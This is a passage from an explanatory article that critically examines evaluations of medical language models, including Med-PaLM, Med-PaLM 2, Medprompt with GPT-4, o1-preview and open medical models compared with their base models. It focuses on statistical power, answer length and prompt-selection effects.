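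The improvement over Flan-PaLM on consensus, harm and missing content is much too large to be explained by chance, and it is impressive for such light training. The apparent tie with the clinicians is much less certain, because the study could have missed a doubling in the rate of possible harm. If the raters had found possible harm in 6% of one set of answers and 12% of the other, the difference would not be statistically significant, treating the two sets as independent samples of 140.

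### Incorrect content did not fall

Med-PaLM did no better than Flan-PaLM on incorrect or inappropriate content, which appeared in 18.7% of its answers and 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's. The difference is only about four answers, well within the margin of error, so the tuning may not have made things worse. But Med-PaLM had roughly 26 such answers and the clinicians had two, a gap too large to be chance. Singhal and colleagues report that 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers had incorrect or inappropriate content of great clinical significance, compared with 8.3% of Flan-PaLM's and none of the clinicians'.

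Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught Med-PaLM to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more chances for mistakes. This could explain why errors did not fall along with omissions, but it can't explain most of the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians. Med-PaLM's median answer was 565.5 characters long, and the clinicians' was 337.5. If errors grew in proportion to length, clinicians writing as much as Med-PaLM would have had incorrect content in about 2.3% of their answers, compared with Med-PaLM's 18.7%. The examples probably got the model to say more about each condition without giving it more reliable knowledge.

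Clinicians saw evidence of incorrectly recalled knowledge in 16.9% of Med-PaLM's answers, down from 23.1% for Flan-PaLM, though this drop could be due to chance. The figure for answers written by clinicians was 3.6%.

Possible harm fell sharply while incorrect content did not, perhaps because much of the harm in Flan-PaLM's answers came from what they left out, such as a warning sign that should send someone to hospital. Med-PaLM's habit of recommending a doctor may also have reassured the raters. They rated only 5.9% of its answers as anything other than "no harm", although 10.7% had a flaw of great clinical significance. So for at least 4.8% of the answers, or about seven, a rater must have marked an important flaw and still expected no harm.

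Google has said that physicians and users judged Med-PaLM to generate "accurate, helpful long-form answers to consumer health questions". "Helpful" is fair, but "accurate" is too strong, because almost one in five of the model's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content.

A more complete answer can also lack the detail that matters most. Singhal and colleagues print several questions for which raters found the clinician's answer incomplete, alongside Med-PaLM's answers. One question is how to stop diarrhoea. The clinician recommends fluids and light meals, and warns against taking Imodium (a common anti-diarrhoea drug) when the cause is an infection. Med-PaLM's answer is more than twice as long and adds possible causes, ways to replace lost salts and advice on when to see a doctor, but it doesn't mention Imodium. The clinician's answer might well be safer for someone who has an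 infection and keeps Imodium at home.

### Med-PaLM 2, one answer at a time

For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues used the same 140 questions and the same rating scheme, now with three physicians per answer for the new model:

| Share of answers that | Med-PaLM | Med-PaLM 2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the scientific consensus | 92.9% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
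| Leave out important content | 15.0% | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Contain inaccurate or irrelevant information | 18.6% | 10.0% | 2.9% |

The two models and the physicians score almost the same on the first three measures. In the last row, Med-PaLM 2's figure is about half its predecessor's and over three times the physicians', but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.066 and p = 0.076).

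The 2023 paper reported significant gains over Med-PaLM on three of the 12 ratings, but running 12 tests carries a good chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004 here. The lowest p-value for the three was 0.022. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the correction in the journal version of the paper, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, and found no significant differences. They call the analysis "largely underpowered", meaning that the sample was too small to detect differences of the size they saw.

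The three ratings per answer also let the researchers check how well the physicians agreed. They report "very good" agreement, with a κ (kappa) above 0.8, on ten of the 12 questions. The version of κ they used is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $A$ is the share of rating pairs that agree and $k$ is the number of possible responses. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Imagine two raters who ignore the answers and each object to a random 5% of them. On a yes-or-no question they agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time, which gives a κ of 0.81. When nearly every answer gets a good rating, a high κ mostly reflects that fact. It does not show that different physicians would pick out the same dangerous answers.

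### Side by side with physicians

Because rating the answers separately had not distinguished them, the researchers compared them directly, using an expanded set of 1,066 consumer questions. For each question, they showed a physician two answers, one from Med-PaLM 2 and one from another physician, in random order and without naming the source. The rater chose one answer or declared a tie on each of nine points. Eight pairs were dropped because of a display fault.

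| Which answer | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reflects the consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Shows better reading comprehension | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Shows better reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Omits more important information | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| Has more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
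| Shows more demographic bias | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| Could cause more severe harm | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Is more likely to cause harm | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

Med-PaLM 2 did better than the physicians on eight of the nine points, and all the differences are highly significant. The exception is again inaccurate or irrelevant content, where raters chose the model's answer as the worse one almost twice as often as the physician's. The rating combines the two faults, so we can't tell how many of the model's answers were wrong and how many only included irrelevant material.

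Raters thought the physician's answer was more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of the pairs. Yet in the separate ratings of the smaller set, 97.1% of the physicians' answers had a low likelihood of harm. So in most of the pairs where the physician's answer was judged more harmful, it would presumably have been rated low-risk on its own. A side-by-side comparison detects small differences very well but doesn't measure their size. If only one answer includes a useful warning, a rater may reasonably call the other riskier, even if the risk is tiny.

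### Does length explain the preference?

On the 140-question set, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, 2.35 times the physicians' median of 337.5. More than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than the longest physician answer, which had 615 characters. This probably weakened the blinding, since a rater who noticed the pattern could often guess which answer came from the model.

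Longer answers also have an advantage on several of the nine points almost by definition. The instructions defined better recall as the mention of a relevant or correct fact, and a longer answer has room for more such facts and is less likely to omit something. The widest lead was on recall (80.1% to 8.8%) and the only loss was on inaccurate or irrelevant content, which is about what we would expect if length mattered a great deal.

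Still, length can't fully explain the ratings. In the 2022 study, laypeople found 91.1% of the clinicians' answers helpful and only 80.3% of Med-PaLM's, although Med-PaLM's were longer. Some of Med-PaLM 2's extra text also improved its answers. When asked for the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM wrote that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it, which is confusing at best. Med-PaLM 2 wrote that typhoid is a bacterial infection and that antibiotics are the best treatment, and it advised completing the full course. The rater preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer on every point except bias, where the two tied.

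The 2023 paper doesn't compare answers of equal length, which would show how much of the preference is due to length. Researchers could make this comparison by limiting the model to 340 characters or asking the physicians to write 800.

The physicians' instructions also put them at a disadvantage. They had unlimited time and could look things up, but they knew only that the reader would be a layperson of average reading comprehension. They had no particular patient or clinical scenario in mind, and Singhal and colleagues note that the physicians were shown no examples of answers that raters would rank higher or lower. Med-PaLM 2 had been trained on worked answers to such questions. A physician's short reply to a question without context may reflect a guess at what the researchers wanted more than how that physician would advise a patient.

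Singhal and colleagues accept most of this. In the 2025 version, they write that the greater length of the model's answers may have contributed to their ratings, as earlier work on chatbot answers had suggested. They say that future evaluations should give physicians an explicit clinical scenario and collect several physicians' answers to each question. They also argue that the best length depends on the situation. If someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, it may be better to ask about their medical history than to list every possible cause. The evaluation couldn't reward this because each question got one reply and no follow-up.

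The pairwise study is good evidence that physicians like Med-PaLM 2's answers as general health information. It is weaker evidence that the model knows more than a physician or that its advice is safer.

### Questions designed to cause trouble

Most of the consumer questions are fairly easy to answer without causing harm, so Singhal and colleagues wrote 240 adversarial questions meant to draw out harmful or biased replies. Of these, 182 concern health equity, such as access to care and differences between population groups, and 58 cover topics including drug use, suicide, COVID-19 and medical misinformation. Four physicians rated each answer.

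| Share of answers that | Med-PaLM | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a low likelihood of harm | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Would cause no harm | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Agree with the scientific consensus | 58.5% | 76.9% |
| Have no inaccurate or irrelevant information | 65.1% | 84.7% |
| Leave out nothing important | 61.4% | 80.8% |

Med-PaLM 2's answers were rated better than Med-PaLM's on all 12 measures (p < 0.001). The share with inaccurate or irrelevant information fell from 34.9% to 15.3%, even though the median answer was almost twice as long (964 characters versus 518). It is unclear how much of the improvement came from medical tuning, because the researchers did not have answers from PaLM 2 rated without that tuning.

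The share of answers that could lead to harm also depended heavily on the choice of questions. For Med-PaLM it was 5.9% on ordinary questions, which made the model look as safe as a clinician, but 38.1% on the adversarial set. For Med-PaLM 2 it was still 21.4% on the adversarial set. There were no physician answers to the adversarial questions, so we don't know how well a person would have done.

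### Preference and safety in real clinical questions

The 2025 paper adds a pilot study with more realistic material. At Stanford Medicine, specialists could send questions that came up during patient care to a consultation service, and Singhal and colleagues selected 20 of them. Med-PaLM 2 answered with the help of a method called chain of retrieval:

1. The model drafts an answer and splits it into separate claims.
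2. It writes search queries to check the claims, and Google search finds relevant studies and websites.
3. It summarises each document.
4. It writes a final answer from the question and the summaries, without seeing its first draft, because the researchers found that it otherwise tended to stick to what it had already written.

Specialists preferred the model's answers to generalist physicians' answers 65% of the time, while generalists liked both kinds of answers about equally. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's in about 60% of comparisons.

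Raters also judged harm separately, and the answers they preferred were not the ones they most often judged harmless. Specialist raters judged 19 of the 20 generalIsts' answers harmless but only 17 of the model's, although they preferred the model's overall. Among generalist raters, 17 of the generalists' answers reached at least 80% agreement that they were harmless, compared with 16 of the model's and 15 of the specialists', which these raters liked best. Differences of one or two answers out of 20 could easily be chance, but they give no reason to treat a preferred answer as safer.

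Even in this pilot, raters had to imagine the harm an answer might cause. The specialists had submitted their questions in 2017 and 2018, years before Med-PaLM 2 existed, so its answers could not have affected those patients' treatment.

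## Can prompting alone match medical fine-tuning?

In November 2023, eight months after Google announced Med-PaLM 2, a team mostly from Microsoft beat its exam scores using OpenAI's GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt, as they describe in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* With their method, Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 and 81.4% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt containing five solved examples.

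### How Medprompt works

Medprompt needs a bank of training questions with known answers. The preparation happens once for each dataset:

1. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
3. If the answer matches the key, the program stores the question with its vector, chain of thought and answer. Otherwise it discards the question.

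Each test question then goes through four more steps:

4. The program embeds the test question and finds the five stored questions nearest to it.
5. It builds a prompt from these five, with their chains of thought, followed by the test question with its options in random order.
6. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer. The program repeats this five times, shuffling the options each time.
7. The most common of the five answers is the final one.

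The distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ in step 4 is

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|},$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

One training question describes a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain in his right ribs. He has an "exhalation dysfunction" at ribs 4 and 5, meaning they are stuck in the lowered position, and the question asks which muscle would help correct it. GPT-4 wrote that the main muscle for this movement was not among the options. It added that the pectoralis minor, a chest muscle, starts at the third to fifth ribs and can pull them down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed. It chose the pectoralis minor, which matches the answer key, so this explanation passes the filter.

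But the explanation describes the movement backwards. When the shoulder blade is fixed, the pectoralis minor lifts those ribs, which is why it helps when they are stuck too low. The filter checks only the final answer, so it can't catch a wrong argument for the right option, a limitation Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

Now suppose that the test question is the one about the man with Parkinson's disease who was given an antiviral drug. Its nearest neighbours might be other questions about tremor or about antivirals. GPT-4 reads them and answers five times (I have invented these results to show the vote):

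| Run | Options A to D | Letter chosen | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levodopa, acyclovir, amantadine, ribavirin | C | Amantadine |
| 2 | Ribavirin, levodopa, acyclovir, amantadine | D | Amantadine |
| 3 | Acyclovir, amantadine, ribavirin, levodopa | A | Acyclovir |
| 4 | Levodopa, ribavirin, amantadine, acyclovir | A | Levodopa |
| 5 | Amantadine, levodopa, ribavirin, acyclovir | A | Amantadine |

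Amantadine wins with three votes. The program has to count votes by drug rather than by letter, because the letter A also came up three times, each time for a different drug.

Shuffling the options helps because language models tend to favour certain positions. Suppose a model picks option A 30% of the time whatever it contains, and otherwise gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. If the right answer stays at D in every run, it gets 42% of the votes on average and the wrong answer at A gets 39%, so a vote over five runs will often go wrong. With shuffled options, the right answer gets 49.5% and each wrong one 16.8%. Google's self-consistency did not shuffle the options, so voting would not remove a bias towards one letter.

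### The scores, and which GPT-4 produced them

| Test set | GPT-4, five examples | Med-PaLM 2, best method | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Medprompt gets 47 more questions right than Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA and about 284 more on MedMCQA, but only one more on PubMedQA. If anything, the comparison favors Med-PaLM 2, because its scores are the best of several prompting methods for each dataset, while Medprompt uses the same method throughout. Medprompt makes five model calls per test question, compared with 44 for ensemble refinement.

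The 8.8-point gain over plain GPT-4 probably overstates the effect of prompting, because the model also changed. The 81.4% baseline came from the first release of GPT-4, in March 2023. *From Medprompt to o1*, a follow-up paper (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), says the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. The 2023 paper doesn't give GPT-4 Turbo's score with the plain prompt.

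GPT-4-base, the version without assistant training, had already scored 86.1% with five plain examples, 4.1 points below Medprompt. Some of Medprompt's gain over the released GPT-4 may therefore come from recovering ability that assistant training had made harder to reach.

### What each part contributed

In an ablation study, Nori and colleagues added the parts of Medprompt one at a time and measured the MedQA score after each. Chains of thought added the most, 3.4 points. Few-shot examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. Using 20 examples and 11 votes instead of five of each raised the score to 90.6%, a gain of only five questions.

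These figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. Suppose chains of thought alone would add 3 points and voting alone 1 point, but both together would add 6. If the researchers add chains of thought first, each part gets credit for 3 points, but if they add voting first, voting gets 1 point and chains of thought get 5. Flan-PaLM is a real example, since chains of thought seemed useless on MedQA until its researchers sampled 11 of them and took a vote.

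A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages each part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts can be added. In the invented example, it gives the chains 4 points and voting 2. It requires a score for every combination of parts, and each added part doubles the number of combinations. Nori and colleagues left that calculation for later work and called their own figures reasonable approximations.

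A separate test compared two sets of worked examples, one with chains of thought that clinicians had written for Google's prompts and one with chains that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA with the clinicians' chains and 86.9% with its own, a difference of about 39 right answers. Both prompts used five fixed examples and no vote.

The rib question shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. The clinician wrote little more than that the pectoralis minor is the only option that starts at the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 wrote a longer explanation that goes through how the muscle would act, although it gets the direction wrong. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations may suit the model's strengths better, or that the experts' may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. The test measured only how often the model picked the right letter after reading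 the examples, so the gain doesn't show that GPT-4 explains medicine better than a clinician. An example could help just by getting the model to write more before it answers.

The full method scored 3.3 points above the 86.9%. If the vote accounts for 2.2 of those points, choosing similar examples for each question added only about 1 point.

### What "no medical training" leaves out

As Nori and colleagues say, GPT-4 achieved its results without special fine-tuning or expert-written prompts, but Medprompt still relies on thousands of exam questions and their answers. These include the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets, which Google used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2. Instead of changing the model's weights, Medprompt looks up five relevant items each time it answers a question. Both methods use a large supply of solved questions in the style of the test.

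A clinic usually has no bank of messages similar to a new patient's, with agreed correct replies, so there would be little data for steps 1 to 4.

This seems to matter little for the exam score. The prompt with five fixed examples needs only five solved questions, and it already scored 86.9%, about the same as Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. The large bank mainly supplies the similar examples, which added about a point. Nearly all the medical knowledge GPT-4 used must have come from its original training.

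With good prompts, GPT-4 matched a medically tuned version of PaLM 2 on exams. But the two base models differ, and GPT-4 might have gained from medical tuning, or PaLM 2 from the prompts used with GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that prompting is as good as tuning. Nori and colleagues say that fine-tuning and prompt engineering may work well together.

### Guarding against a prompt that fits only the test

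A researcher who tries many prompts on the same questions and keeps the best may end up with one that suits those particular questions. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until their prompting method, Medprompt, was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the others, and scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine datasets.

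This is good evidence that the prompt design did not overfit. It can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions during its original training, because any leaked questions would be spread similarly across both parts.

Nori and colleagues also tested Medprompt on eight sets of exam questions mostly from outside medicine. Six covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and two came from the US licensing exam for nurses. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, Medprompt raised the average score by 7.3 points on these eight sets and by 7.1 points on the medical exams.

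Medprompt's gains were nearly equal on medical and non-medical exams, which suggests that it helps GPT-4 answer multiple-choice questions in general, by letting it work through the options and by reducing the effect of occasional mistakes. If it worked by drawing out clinical reasoning, the medical gain should have been larger. The comparison is slightly less clean because the non-medical group includes two nursing sets, and an average can hide differences between subjects. Still, Medprompt helps as much in accounting and law as in medicine, so a higher MedQA score is no reason to think that GPT-4's clinical judgement improved.

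### o1-preview needs less help

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer, so they produce something like a chain of thought without being prompted to. Nori and colleagues (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple zero-shot prompt. It got about 51 questions wrong, compared with about 125 for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

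It did not score highest on every benchmark. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions it scored 93.6%, below Medprompt's 95.8%. With zero-shot prompts, it scored 80.7% on the official self-assessment for Step 3 of the US licensing exam, about the same as GPT-4 (81.3%) and the newer GPT-4o (80.6%), so its 96.0% on MedQA does not carry over to every set of licensing-style questions. However, it scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended.

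The researchers then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview separately, with three runs of each test because the model's answers vary:

- Five solved examples lowered the MedQA score. Across all the benchmarks, few-shot prompts had mixed effects and did slight harm on average.
- A tailored prompt, which described the task in more detail and asked the model to think deeply, helped slightly.
- A vote over several runs with shuffled options raised the score on every benchmark.

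Nori and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have confused the model, and OpenAI warns in its guide that too much added context can hurt performance. The examples had helped GPT-4 partly because they showed it how to lay out its reasoning, which o1-preview had already learned to do. Voting still helped, presumably because even a model that reasons well makes some random errors.

Prompts could also change how long o1-preview reasoned. One prompt said that the user was in an emergency and needed a fast answer. Another told the model to take its time and added, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." The second prompt produced more reasoning and generally better scores.

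Each four-point gain in accuracy raised the cost about tenfold. At October 2024 prices, running all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 for 88% accuracy (GPT-4o with few-shot examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes). Each step added about 51 right answers, which cost roughly 90 cents each in the first step and $9 each in the second. o1-preview already scored 96.0% with the simple prompt, so voting can have added very little on MedQA.

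### Do prompts still raise scores for newer models?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked at this. Most find that careful prompting now does little for reasoning models but can still make a large difference to other models.

*Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* (2025) measured how prompting affected the scores of OpenAI's models. The researchers asked each model 100 questions from exams at a Taiwanese medical school five times, with and without an instruction to act as an expert medical educator and justify its reasoning step by step. On the midterm exam, the instruction raised GPT-3.5's score from 59.2% to 69.8% and GPT-4's from 81.4% to 84.6%. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1 showed no significant change. The paper's tables give inconsistent scores for the newer models, and GPT-4's gain is about three questions, so only GPT-3.5's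 gain is clearly large.

A larger Stanford study, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), covered more kinds of model. It compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The table shows results for MedBullets, a set of 308 licensing-style questions, and MedCalc-Bench, in which the model must calculate a value from a patient's notes. "Standard" is a direct question with no request for reasoning, and "best" is the highest score from the other four methods.

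| Model | MedBullets, standard | MedBullets, best | MedCalc-Bench, standard | MedCalc-Bench, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.9% | 72.7% | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.0% | 70.8% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 73.4% | 18.8% | 27.0% |
| o3-mini | 81.2% | 82.5% | 34.0% | 34.7% |

The scores of o3-mini, the only reasoning model here (Claude ran without its reasoning mode), barely changed. It answered four more MedBullets questions correctly, but choosing the best of four results after seeing the scores would produce a small gain even if the prompts made no difference. On MedCalc-Bench, a better prompt moved Claude from 13 points behind o3-mini to just ahead of it, so a ranking of models can depend on whether the prompt lets the weaker-looking model reason.

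Almost all the benefit came from asking for reasoning. A simple request for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Aali and colleagues also used programs that automatically search for better instructions and examples. These reached 66.3%, but made each prompt more than 1,700 tokens longer.

Medprompt itself did no better than this on hard questions. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, collected 862 questions that fewer than half of their tested models had answered correctly. They then tried several methods on them:

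| Model | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| o3-mini | 33.0% | 32.3% | 33.6% |

The researchers selected the questions partly because o3-mini and the other models got them wrong with plain prompts. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a second attempt would do better with any prompt. The three methods' gains over o3-mini's plain-prompt score of 27.8% therefore may not show that the methods helped. Comparing the methods with each other is more reliable. Medprompt beat an ordinary chain of thought with o3-mini, but only by an amount within the variation between runs, and it scored lower with GPT-4o. This makes sense for questions that most models get wrong, since voting doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

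Asking for reasoning can also lower scores. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) added chain-of-thought instructions to the prompts for four medical multiple-choice benchmarks. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, fell by 0.6 points from 58.7%. GPT-4.1 mini's average fell by 7.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 19.8.

Worse medical reasoning is an unlikely explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of nearly 20 points, because the same kind of instruction lowered its score by only 1.7 points when the researchers asked for short written answers instead of letters. More likely, the scoring program could not read the format of many of its multiple-choice replies. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gained 17.8 points, but it started from 13.4%, which is lower than random guessing would score. Neither change is a good measure of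 the model's medical knowledge.

The same problem affects small medical models. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model. On MedMCQA it scored 47.6% with a direct question, 41.9% with a chain of thought and 35.7% with three solved examples. The chain of thought corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct ones wrong. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

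MedGemma had only 256 tokens for each reply, so some of its chains may have been cut off before they reached an answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written reply and took the letter the model gave the highest probability, the score rose to 51.8%, better than with any prompt they tried. Changing the order of the options changed the model's answer 59.1% of the time. Voting over four orders helped here too, scoring 49.0% on 1,000 questions, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order.

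Solved examples may still help when a task has an unusual output format. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on tasks such as marking every chemical name in a text, classifying documents and writing summaries. Five examples raised its average score from 0.477 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1. The older GPT-4o gained less, from 0.445 to 0.461, so newer models do not always benefit less from examples.

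Recent models score so high on medical exams that better prompts can add little. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, with about 53 wrong answers. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 Japanese exam questions, with no significant differences between them. Medprompt cut GPT-4's errors by nearly half compared with a plain prompt. The same proportional cut would add only about two points to GPT-5's MedQA score.

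## Do medically trained models beat general ones?

Comparing GPT-4's scores with Med-PaLM 2's can't isolate the effect of Google's medical training, because the two have different base models. A cleaner test compares a medical model with the base model its developers started from. Anyone can do this with open models by downloading both versions and giving them the same questions.

### Two ways to train a medical model

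In continued medical pretraining, developers further train a finished general model on medical papers and guidelines so that it gets better at predicting the next token of such text. The other common method is supervised fine-tuning on exam questions and answers, which Google used for Med-PaLM 2.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, list the training data of ten medical language models. Three families show the range:

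- **Meditron** is Meta's Llama 2 with continued pretraining on clinical guidelines and research papers.
- **BioMistral** started from Mistral 7B, a small general model, and had continued pretraining on open-access papers.
- **Med42** comes from Llama 2 and later Llama 3. Its training data includes MedQA and MedMCQA questions, medical flashcards and general conversations.

Seven papers introduced the ten models. Only four of the papers compared the medical model with its base model, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

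### The paired comparison

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, ran the missing comparison for seven of these models. They used 13 test sets: MedQA with four and with five options, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects. For each pair of models and each test set, they did the following:

1. They generated ten random prompt layouts, added one written by hand, and drew ten different sets of three solved examples.
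2. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and kept the best one, separately for the medical model and its base. (If a medical model came with a recommended layout, they kept that and searched only for examples.)
3. They ran both models on the test questions, each with its own best prompt.
4. They calculated the difference in accuracy and checked whether chance could explain it.

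The difference over $n$ questions is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - g_i),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the medical model got question $i$ right and 0 if not, and $g_i$ is the same for the general model. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. To find the margin of error, the researchers drew $n$ questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated $D$. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. If the whole range was above zero, the medical model won. If it was all below zero, the medical model lost, and anything else was a tie.

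On average, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The table shows each model's percentages as numbers of test sets.

| Medical model | Base model | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
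| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

(Clinical-Camel has only 11 comparisons because its developers had trained it on MedQA questions.)

Two small models, Meditron 7B and BioMedGPT-LM, account for 22 of the 34 losses. The other five won 11 times and lost 12 times, with 40 ties. So medical training badly hurt two models and made little difference to most of the others. Without solved examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM 70B had more losses than wins, so only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without examples, though its scores were fairly low.

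A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good. The MMLU subjects have between 100 and 310 test questions each, so a medical model could be a few points better on one of them and still tie.

Many of the losses also seem to come from how the models formatted their answers. The scoring program counted a reply as wrong if it named several options or none. When the researchers restricted the models to the option letters, the medical models won 11.2% of the comparisons, tied 74.2% and lost 14.6%. Continued training on research papers may have made some models worse at giving a clear answer without removing much of their medical knowledge, but it rarely added knowledge that the tests could detect. One likely reason is that the general models had already seen the same material, since common pretraining collections include papers from PubMed, the main source for most of the medical models.

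### How a shared prompt creates a gain

Developers usually test their new model and its base with the same prompt, which sounds fair. But models differ in which layouts suit them. Suppose two models score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt layout | Medical model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 64% |
| B | 66% | 70% |

A developer who tunes the prompt on the medical model will choose layout A and report a 6-point gain over the general model. If each model is tested with its own best layout, both score 70%.

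Clinical-Camel's results also depended on how the prompts were chosen. With prompts chosen separately for each model, it won none of its 11 comparisons with Llama 2 and lost four. When Jeong and colleagues gave Llama 2 the prompts they had chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won six and lost none. The best prompt layouts for the two models can look almost the same. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, Clinical-Camel's best layout put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2's put three hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

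The effect is larger still if researchers skip the significance test, because a one-question lead then counts as a win. With a shared prompt, no significance test and no solved examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. A gain of a few points under one shared prompt is therefore weak evidence that medical training helped, though some published gains may still be real.

### Clinical notes and further fine-tuning

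Exam questions might not show the benefit of medical training, so the 2025 version of the study added eight test sets based on real clinical notes. It also added three Med42 models. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%.

Those figures rest on 30 comparisons, from ten models on only three test sets. The other five test sets were excluded because their notes were too long to fit alongside solved examples. In one of the three, the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage in a note, and in the other two it works out what an abbreviation stands for. These skills are useful but are a small part of clinical work. There were fewer ties than on the exam questions, probably because the test sets have between 1,422 and 3,458 questions, so smaller differences count as significant.

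Without solved examples in the prompt, the researchers could use all eight sets, and the medical models won 28% of comparisons and lost 36%. Clinical-Camel won on seven sets and the first version of Med42 on six, and neither lost on any. Both were built on Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction tuning, and both were trained on conversations as well as medical material. Their advantage may therefore come partly from training in how to respond to requests. With examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of its three comparisons, although Med42 still won two.

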